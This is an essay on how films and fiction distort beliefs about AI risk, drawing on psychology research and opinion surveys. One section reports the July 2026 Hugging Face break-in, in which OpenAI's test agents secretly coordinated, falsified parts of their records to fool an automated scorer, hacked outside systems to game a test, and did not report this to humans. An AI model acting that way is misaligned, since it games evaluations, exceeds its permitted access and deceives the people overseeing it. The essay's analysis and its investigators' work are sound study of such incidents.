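A fight is winnable if humans still have a real chance after the AI has turned against them. Without that chance, a story has no suspense, and one about a superintelligence that wins immediately would be over in minutes. Stories with winnable fights encourage people to believe that they could make up for a failure to design AI safely by defeating it afterwards. This belief lowers their estimate of the risk because it makes losing seem less likely.

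Yudkowsky also objected to reasoning from stories in which humans lose. Humans lose a long war in *The Matrix*, the film his listeners thought of. They also lose in the scenario he wanted people to consider instead, which *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* describes as "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers". The film is misleading about how long they would have to fight back. Asking who would win makes sense in a war, but it is too late to ask if the outcome depends on how engineers build the machine.

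*The Terminator* is the clearest example of a winnable fight. Skynet starts a nuclear war that kills most of humanity, but the survivors still defeat it. It sends its assassin back in time only because it is losing. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a single astronaut shuts HAL down by hand.

The plot of *The Matrix* leaves humans a fight they can win, even though they lost the war long before the film begins. The machines use living people as a source of power, so billions of humans remain for the rebels to free. Bostrom's paperclip machine would have no such need for living people.

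Humans lose in the other three works, so writers are evidently willing to show defeat, but they rarely leave out the struggle. *R.U.R.* ends with mankind destroyed, but the robots inherit the Earth and Čapek closes with two of them in love, so it is not the kind of ending Bostrom found missing from films. Colossus also wins, but it keeps its subjects alive, and the engineers spend much of the film on secret plans to disarm it. *Ex Machina* ends in defeat for two men in a remote house.

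A real fight against AI might be winnable. If AI improves gradually, without the sudden jump that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind, people may be able to stop the first systems that turn against them. A film about such a system could realistically show a human victory, but viewers could not infer from it how a fight against a superintelligence would go.

### The well-timed crisis

In a well-timed crisis, an unmistakable warning comes before the disaster, and someone's choice at the last moment decides the outcome. Writers need the warning so that the audience knows what to dread, and they need the late choice because a decision made in a committee room ten years earlier has little tension. Goode found a related pattern across the science fiction he discussed, a tipping point at which machine intelligence takes on a life of its own.

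People who expect events to follow this schedule may conclude that they can safely wait until the danger is obvious. This lowers their estimate of the risk, because failure to act in time seems unlikely, and makes early precautions look premature.

A plot may need an elaborate device to give its heroes a warning, such as time travel in the *Terminator* films. Skynet's attack takes the world by surprise, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared. The heroes know about it only because visitors from the future tell them, and in the second film they also learn the date. The warning in *2001* arises more naturally. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working, and the crew discuss disconnecting HAL, which gives it a reason to kill them.

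Two of the films break the pattern. Before starting Colossus, its builders make it impossible to switch off, so they have already made the important decision when the first sign of trouble appears. In *Ex Machina*, Ava's maker warns Caleb that she has been manipulating him, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the locks to let her escape.

Real dangers don't always give a visible warning that people act on in time. Bostrom mentions that before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but otherwise the first visible sign would have been the end of the world. He also notes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it, so a clear warning is not always enough.

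Assuming that no warning will come would be the opposite mistake. Whether one comes depends largely on whether weaker AI systems misbehave noticeably before stronger ones exist.

### How common the patterns are

Six famous works are a small sample, and several researchers have surveyed much larger ones. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, examined 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

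| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
| Power over others | AI turning against us |

Only the fear of an uprising requires a machine enemy, since the other three could come true without a villain or a war. The scheme shows the range of the stories but not how many works belong in each category.

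Stories about AI going wrong are less varied. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* says that most shows on the subject develop the theme of *The Terminator*, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. Saffari and colleagues (2021), summarized in *Position* (2024), studied the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots they examined, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact at an almost human level. They found a common plot in which people look down on self-aware machines that want to survive, leading to a conflict that threatens humanity.

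Osawa and colleagues chose 115 fictional AIs with the help of experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. The researchers scored each AI from 0 to 1 on features such as consciousness and friendliness, then used a statistical analysis to divide them into four types. The largest was the human type, with 46 members (40%), including Astro Boy and several of Asimov's robots. The others were 26 "buddies" such as HAL, 25 "infrastructure" AIs such as Skynet and 18 simple "machines".

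The first three of these types had average consciousness scores between 0.81 and 0.85. The simple machines averaged 0.08 for consciousness and only 0.04 for the generality of their abilities. So the typical fictional AI in this collection is either conscious or narrow in its abilities. Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't fit any of the four types, because its danger requires great ability but no humanlike inner life.

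The average friendliness scores for the four types ranged from 0.56 to 0.84, all on the friendly side of the midpoint, which is evidence against the view that science fiction mostly depicts hateful machines. The selection may partly explain these scores, since the experts looked for variety and nearly half of the works came from Japan. The collection is therefore a better guide to what writers have imagined than to what Western cinema audiences have seen.

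Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, got a much more negative result. They had a language model recall important decisions by AIs and robots in 824 works, then asked people which choices were acceptable in a sample of 51 dilemmas. Only 21.2% of the decisions in the original stories agreed with human values. Selection also partly explains the low figure, since the researchers had asked for works in which a machine makes an ethical or unethical decision.

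Their breakdown of why the machines behaved badly is more useful here. Misread directives accounted for 14.8% of the reasons, utilitarian calculation for 14.6%, conflicting goals for 11.9% and self-preservation for only 5.1%. In a typical case, the autopilot in *WALL-E* stops the ship's passengers from returning to Earth because it is still following a secret order based on outdated information. The figures are rough because they come from a model's memory of the plots. Sermanet and colleagues admit that the model wrongly listed preserving the planet as Skynet's motive for attacking.

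The surveys support a narrower complaint than the one about hateful villains. Fictional AIs often have conscious, humanlike minds, but many of the dangerous ones are following bad instructions or pursuing a goal too literally. The figures cover what the machines are like and why they act, but not how often humans win or how much warning they get, so the claim that winnable fights and well-timed crises dominate AI fiction still rests on examples.

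### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

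The agents were taking a hacking test. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that received one began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They already knew how to produce the right answers dishonestly, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for it. They hoped to find information about this scorer on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they had.

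Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for around 60. For roughly 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. They also warned that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It had itself taken a small part in the attack.

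The motives on the list do not include hatred, revenge or a wish for freedom. Unlike Skynet, which fought to survive, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the others. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Someone watching for a machine that resented its makers would have missed this attack, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky would have expected.

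But the agents were not simply indifferent either. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. Most carried on anyway, and one gave the human-sounding excuse that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The analysis also found a wish to help peers, or something like it, in 21 of the 100 agents. A researcher suggested that this might come from training, since OpenAI had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Imagining a vengeful robot or a paperclip machine would not have prepared people for this behavior.

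The secret coordination could have come from a film. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified part of them. Their stated reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, whereas in a film they would have been deceiving their human overseers. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. However, no agent reported the attack to a human, and no more than six appear to have considered reporting it.

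Humans did regain control of Hugging Face's systems, as a winnable fight would require, but there wasn't much of a battle. A large share of the agents, including all the main organizers of the attack, stopped running at the same time early on July 12. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, although agents went on to break further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The model was far from a superintelligence, so the outcome is little evidence of whether people could win against one.

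The timing was unlike that of a film crisis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An earlier sign of trouble came on July 4, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company opened a security investigation, paused some tests, worked on the weakness it had found and replaced the affected system, which also erased the messages agents had left for one another. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day the new agents were exchanging messages again. The outage was a real warning, but it looked like an ordinary technical fault, and OpenAI's response was not enough.

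The break-in is a warning about more capable systems, so stories are right that a warning can come before a disaster. But this warning was hard to interpret even afterwards. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis to make sense of them. The attack also had no final confrontation or last-minute decision. As it wound down, one of the remaining agents got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

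## How imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely

A film can distort someone's estimate of AI risk even if that person never mistakes it for evidence. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who imagine an event tend to judge it more likely afterwards, although imagining it gives them no new information. The experiments dealt with elections, floods, murders and everyday meetings. They show how a film could affect beliefs about AI, but finding out whether films do so would require studies of those beliefs.

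### Ease of imagining

Availability, or judging by how easily examples come to mind, is often a sensible shortcut because common things are usually easier to recall, as Tversky and Kahneman found in *Availability* (1973). But nobody can recall a superintelligence taking over. For events like that, people may use what Tversky and Kahneman later called the simulation heuristic, and judge an event likely because it is easy to imagine.

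Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season. But their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. This is odd, because a team earns its invitation largely by winning games, and it suggests that imagining an outcome doesn't change every belief connected with it.

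In earlier studies, people had explained why a hypothetical event might occur, and their own reasons, rather than imagining the event, may have convinced them. To test this, Carroll had some students explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) list later experiments with similar results, in which people imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease. They tested the effect of imagining the same scene repeatedly, as fans of a film might. Thirty students in Boston listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random into prompts. For each prompt, a student had 12.5 seconds to imagine a meeting that might happen within five years and would feel positive, negative or neutral. On the last day, the students imagined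 half of the scenes once and the other half four times, and rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5.

De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, ran nearly the same experiment on past events. Students recalled things that had really happened to them and imagined each one going better, worse or just differently. Repetition had the opposite effect:

| Imagined scene | Plausibility after one repetition | Plausibility after four |
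|---|---|---|
| Future, positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Future, negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Future, neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Past, going better | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Past, going worse | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Past, going differently | 3.93 | 3.86 |

In the experiment on the future, repeatedly imagining emotional scenes made them seem more plausible, while the small rise for neutral scenes could easily be due to chance. The students had at first rated emotional scenes as less plausible than neutral ones. This was reasonable, since the half who were asked about their next five years expected 44% of their daily experiences to be neutral and only 18% to be negative. After four repetitions, the difference had disappeared. This fits Bostrom's suspicion that stories favor exciting futures over dull ones, although the experiment was small and the students were imagining their own lives.

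De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly imagine a different past compare it with what really happened and notice how much would have had to change. People imagining the future have no actual events to compare it with. This is mostly true of imagined futures with advanced AI, which makes detailed records of real incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, more valuable.

In the same experiment, repetition made the alternative pasts easier to imagine and more detailed, yet they seemed less plausible. Ease of imagining evidently matters, but the simulation heuristic can't be the whole explanation.

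Research on memory suggests a similar effect. In a 1991 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to list either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those who listed twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had struggled to think of so many. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* combines 263 studies of this kind and finds a medium-sized effect, of which the feeling of ease accounts for about a third to a half. Journals' preference for positive results may have inflated the effect by up to a third.

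If being easy to imagine makes an outcome seem more likely, people will also underestimate the probability of outcomes that are hard to picture. A war against robots is easy to picture because it looks like other wars, which people have seen on screen. It is much harder to picture a superintelligence winning by means that no human has thought of.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

Every detail an author adds to a story makes it less probable. A Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States can't be more probable than a break in relations for any reason, because the first is one way for the second to happen. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts.

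In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate.)

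Students in Canada made a similar mistake when estimating the probability of a flood that would drown more than a thousand people. Their estimate was 2.2% for such a flood somewhere in North America, but 3.1% for one that followed an earthquake in California.

The forecasters have a reasonable defense. Each saw only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted himself. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a cause that the others had overlooked, in which case their higher figure could be the better one and the other group's was too low. If so, the story gave them what Wei Dai called insight. At least one of the figures must still be wrong, but the detailed story may not have been what misled people.

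The defense fails when the same person sees both options. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the second option instead said that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and a different man was over 55, 29% made the error. A man's age seems to explain his heart attack, and this link made the combination seem more probable.

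People also make this error when betting, so it isn't just a confusion about the word "probable". In another experiment, students could bet on sequences of colors from a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does. But the longer one contains more green and so looks more typical of the die, and 65% of the students playing for real money chose it.

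Tversky and Kahneman remarked that an invasion followed by a diplomatic crisis makes a better story than a crisis alone. Nearly two decades later, Bostrom named a similar idea good-story bias.

### Experts who imagined too many futures

Businesses sometimes pay consultants to run scenario exercises, in which managers invent detailed stories about how the world might change. This is supposed to make the managers less sure of the future they already expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the method on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop.

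According to Econlib's summary of the results, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when the options cover every possibility without overlapping. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts pictured Quebec seceding, then the eastern provinces trying to stay with Ontario, then Alberta exploring closer ties with the United States. They rated each story as more likely after imagining it, but did not lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

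Dividing every figure by 1.58 makes the probabilities add up to 100% and turns a 40% into about 25%, but it doesn't correct the forecasts if the exercise inflated some possibilities more than others. Tetlock found that his experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which also made their forecasts less accurate.

Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, and "foxes", who, according to Cato Unbound, draw on many tools and are comfortable with uncertainty. Foxes generally predict better, but in the scenario exercise, foxes who specialized in the topic made the largest errors, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities and kept their original views. By analogy, people who willingly explore many strange futures for AI could overestimate how likely all of them are, including the pleasant ones.

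### One path and many routes

Suppose a story about an AI takeover has ten steps, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step likely may conclude that the whole story is likely, even though it probably won't come true.

The 11% is the probability of an AI takeover by the route the story describes, not by any route. Adding detail to the story makes that route less likely without making a takeover less likely overall. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to a takeover, each with a probability of only 3%. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 46%.

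If the ten-step story is added to those twenty routes, the probability of a takeover by at least one of them is about 51%. Proving the story impossible lowers this only to 46%, so a critic can refute it completely and leave most of the risk in place.

The result changes if the routes are not independent. Suppose all twenty require that a sudden jump to superintelligence be possible, and that the probability of this is 10%. If it is possible, each route has a 30% chance, so each still has an overall probability of 3%. But the chance that at least one happens is now just under 10%, because in nine cases out of ten they all fail together. In this example the sudden jump is a load-bearing assumption, a step without which the conclusion no longer follows, so a critic who refutes it refutes all twenty stories.

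The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes. If twenty independent safeguards each have a 3% chance of preventing a takeover, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. A person who lists many ways for things to go wrong and only one way for them to go right has not yet compared how likely the good and bad outcomes are.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will rate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps above an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A filmgoer might therefore overestimate how likely the plot of *The Terminator* is and underestimate how likely people are to lose control of AI in some way.

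### Absorption in a story

The people in these experiments read a sentence or imagined a scene for a few seconds, while a good novel or film holds people's attention for hours. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied transportation, their term for a state in which a person's attention, feelings and mental images are all focused on a story. They expected absorbed readers to be less likely to argue with what they read.

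In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death. Some students read it as a newspaper report and others as a short story from a fiction magazine. Afterwards they answered questions about their beliefs and about how absorbed they had been. On an index of how common they thought such killings were, the more absorbed students scored 11.35 on average and the less absorbed ones 10.26. The index combined two questions with eight possible answers each, so the gap is about one step on one question.

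The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were, and almost none to their beliefs. Among those who remembered the label correctly, those who thought they had read fiction rated violence as more common than those who thought they had read news. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,742 people who read a story online after an introduction that presented it as either true or fictional, and likewise found no difference in how they read it. These results support Yudkowsky's view that knowing a film is fiction does not stop it from influencing people.

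Green and Brock cautioned that their first experiment could not show that absorption changed anyone's beliefs. People who already thought violence was common might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock therefore asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the reading, and found that those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. In a later experiment with 258 people, they gave some readers instructions that reduced absorption, and those readers' beliefs also agreed less with the story.

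There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to films about AI. Everyone in the first experiment read about the murder, so the comparison measures the effect of absorption, not the total effect of the story. The murder was also realistic. Even a student who thought the story was fiction could reasonably infer that something similar might happen in a real shopping mall, whereas a story about time-travelling robots offers much less to learn from.

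### False facts from fiction

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested whether readers pick up errors from stories. They gave people short stories containing both true and false claims about the world, followed by a general knowledge test. Readers used information from the stories in their answers, including the errors, and did so more after reading a story repeatedly. They knew they were doing this, but reading also made them more inclined to believe that they had known the answers before the experiment, even wrong answers that people rarely gave without reading the story.

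Knowing the truth beforehand does not seem to keep people from being misled by stories. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that stories misled people as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't. This was true even for questions they had first answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested ways to protect readers from picking up errors in stories. Making readers judge after every sentence whether it contained an error helped, although Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, notes that they later repeated 5% of the errors they had spotted. Warning readers that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did simplifying the stories, which should have left readers more attention to spare.

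Stories may not be a worse source of errors than other texts. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons on both sides. Absorbed readers may not check the facts, but readers who are following the plot may also not remember minor ones. The beliefs that matter for AI are rarely minor details. If a machine in a film becomes dangerous at the moment it becomes conscious, the link between consciousness and danger is part of the plot, so viewers are likely to remember it. These experiments did not test whether viewers also come to believe it.

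### Which findings have held up

Yudkowsky compared films to a wheel of fortune in his 2008 chapter. He had made a similar argument in his 2007 essay, based on research into priming, in which a word or image that people barely notice affects what they think or do next. Much of that research now looks unreliable. The website Replication Index uses published statistics to estimate how well results would hold up if someone repeated the experiments. It gave the chapter on priming the worst score of any chapter in Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

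This removes one of the essay's supports, but the general claim doesn't rely on it. People know when they are watching a film, so evidence about barely noticed words was never very relevant. The experiments on imagining and on reading stories are closer to watching a film, and their results don't depend on whether priming works.

The research on availability, which the 2008 chapter used instead, has done better in replication. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1973 experiment on the positions of letters in words, with about 2,900 people. The attempt succeeded. But the experiment concerns how people recall words, so the replication only indirectly supports the idea that films affect forecasts.

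### Training in scenario thinking

The strongest counterexample to a general warning against imagined futures comes from a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored for four years. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. In its simplest form, a Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

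Some of the forecasters learned to work with scenarios and others with probabilities, for example by looking up how often similar events had happened. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that each kind of training improved accuracy by around 10%. So imagining possible futures helped these forecasters, although it had harmed Tetlock's experts.

Tetlock worked on both studies. The likely explanation is what the training contained. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, by Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, quotes its steps. Forecasters first learned to make the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up correctly, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do. They then questioned their assumptions, identified the main causes, and considered the best and worst cases. An earlier version also warned them against predicting too much change. The training therefore taught people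 to imagine more futures and to resist the errors that come from doing so. Nobody yet knows which part caused the improvement, and Chang and colleagues left that question to future research.

Imagining scenarios without such rules has less support. Wicke and colleagues had 40 Turkish students brainstorm what might follow if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The government made that decision a few weeks later, and 45% of the students' predictions came true within six months. The researchers thought the method was promising, but they didn't compare these students with others who made forecasts without brainstorming. Whether 45% is a good result also depends on how obvious the predictions were.

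### How to reduce the bias

Carroll's election experiment suggests that people who have imagined a Carter victory should also imagine a Ford victory, to offset the effect of the first scenario on their forecast. But Wicke and colleagues describe research in which people who read a second, opposing scenario moved their forecasts too far toward it. Tetlock's experts show that people who imagine both outcomes may also raise the probability they assign to each. Imagining the opposite is safer when people also make their probabilities add up to 100%.

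Asking for numbers of cases instead of percentages also reduces the error. In one version of the heart attack question, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who had had one and were over 55. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, the error rate fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used results of this kind to argue that many supposed biases disappear when people think in frequencies, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this case, the error became much less common but did not disappear.

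Someone who has just watched *The Matrix* could use the same method. Out of 100 possible futures with very capable AI, they could first estimate how many involve people losing control of it, then how many of those include a long war, and then how many of those have machines keeping humans alive in capsules. Each number can be no larger than the one before. The answers will still be guesses, but imagining the capsules can no longer raise the first estimate.

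## What science fiction has done to beliefs about AI

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected films to distort what people believe about AI. The experiments on imagining events and reading stories make this plausible, but they were not about machines. Other researchers have asked people what they watch and what they think of robots and AI, with mixed results.

Most of these studies compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. A difference in their beliefs doesn't show that films caused it, because people choose what to watch. Someone who already likes or fears machines may seek out films about robots. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a film, a picture or a phrase.

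The studies also mostly measured whether people like or support a technology, which is different from how dangerous they think it is. A person can think an AI takeover is very unlikely and still want governments to ban research that might lead to one.

### The "killer robots" label

In 2013, activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Critics accused the campaign of using images from films to frighten people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans and described the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She asked half of the respondents about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most respondents opposed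 the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% overall were strongly opposed.

Carpenter and Kevin Young published a more elaborate test in 2018, which they summarized on Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind, and half answered it afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on views in the sample as a whole.

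Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and that a reminder of science fiction further increased the opposition of the heaviest viewers. The reminder probably did cause that increase, because Young and Carpenter controlled who got it, although a result that appears only in a small part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke. They did not control how many films people had watched over the years, so something else about the fans could explain their greater opposition.

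Opinion on these weapons can shift with how a survey presents them. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, wrote on Duck of Minerva (2016) that support rises when people read that the weapons are more necessary. This makes it more striking that a phrase from *The Terminator* had no effect.

Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because killer robots are scary, whatever they are called. Her experiment supports only the narrower claim that the label "killer robots" adds no fear. Respondents who read "autonomous weapons" had known the *Terminator* films for decades and may have pictured the same machine. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, only a few mentioned science fiction, and the rest gave moral or tactical reasons. This partly answers the objection, though people don't always know where their reasons come from.

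### Do science fiction viewers fear AI more?

For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) gave 287 people a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots and a list of twelve films. Those who had seen more of the films had warmer attitudes, even though about half of the films showed robots in a bad light. The correlation was 0.28, so film viewing accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

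Respondents who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E*, which all have sympathetic robots, had warmer attitudes toward robots. Having seen *The Terminator* or *2001* made no detectable difference. Riek and colleagues suggested that people might get used to robots by meeting them on screen, but acknowledged that people who enjoy science fiction are probably more interested in technology to begin with. Nearly half of the respondents were queuing at a London film event to see a robot that copied people's facial expressions, so they were hardly a typical crowd.

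These results are compatible with Young and Carpenter's, because a science fiction fan may like the idea of a household robot and still object to a robot that decides whom to shoot.

The best survey evidence on AI itself comes from Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. In the first survey, they asked what came to mind when people thought of AI. The most common answer by far was "robots". About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people (2%) named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and another 56 (3%) mentioned the end of the world or machines taking over.

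Yudkowsky complained that more than half of the people he talked to brought up a film as soon as he mentioned advanced AI. The survey suggests that his experience was unusual, but he was talking about machines smarter than humans, which may remind people of films more than the words "artificial intelligence" do.

Watching science fiction did not predict whether people described AI as a danger, whether they supported its development, or how their support changed over the six months. Brewer and colleagues did find differences when they looked at combinations of habits. The table gives the support their statistical model predicted for the second survey, on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favor).

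| Other habit | Seldom watches science fiction | Often watches science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Often follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Often talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed the news became more favorable to AI, and fans who talked about technology with friends and family became less so. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI in 2020, led fans to discount the frightening films, while people in conversation dwelt on those films because they are more fun to discuss. This explanation is a guess, since nobody recorded the conversations. Accounting for the combinations of fandom with news or conversation added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in attitudes that the model explained. If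 the tone of the news matters, the result may not hold after a year in which AI researchers' warnings of extinction made headlines.

Following the same people over time is better than questioning them once, because it shows whose views changed. It still can't rule out that some trait led people both to watch science fiction and to change their minds.

### When researchers choose the film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full films. One group saw *Robot and Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief with dementia befriends his care robot. The other saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots and is about a man who claims to have built a time machine.

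The students who saw the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of what a care robot was. The groups differed by a full point on a five-point scale, and by almost as much two weeks later. This is solid evidence that a film can give people a lasting picture of a technology they have never encountered. The result is also unsurprising, because the questions were about what robots could do for elderly people, and the students had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot do it.

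The film had no clear effect on whether students would want such a robot for themselves or their relatives. The estimated difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect. The film made the idea clearer, students with a clearer idea felt more at ease with it, and those who felt more at ease were more willing to use a robot. Only the first of these steps was tested by random assignment, while the other two are correlations between students' answers.

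Brewer and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment, led by James Bingaman, in which people read a short text about AI with pictures. Support for AI was lowest among people who read about AI getting out of control and saw menacing machines such as Skynet, and highest among those who read about social progress and saw friendly robots. A frightening picture may therefore strengthen a frightening argument. The experiment measured opinions right after people saw the pictures, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

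A gentle film about a care robot is also weak evidence of how *The Terminator* affects viewers. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous invention might have made students less willing to use robots.

### The imagination gap

Interviews can show how people use films when they think about the future, though they can't measure a film's effect. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) is based on interviews with 60 students at universities in Budapest, half of them interviewed in 2021 and 2022 and the other half in 2024 and 2025. None was studying science or engineering. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

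Students found it easy to imagine bad futures. They described burning cities, robot dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, and about a third of them used a film as shorthand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were less developed. They hoped for better hospitals and robots that wash the dishes, but usually described a world otherwise much like the present. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and argue that science fiction has given people ready-made plots for disaster but almost none for success.

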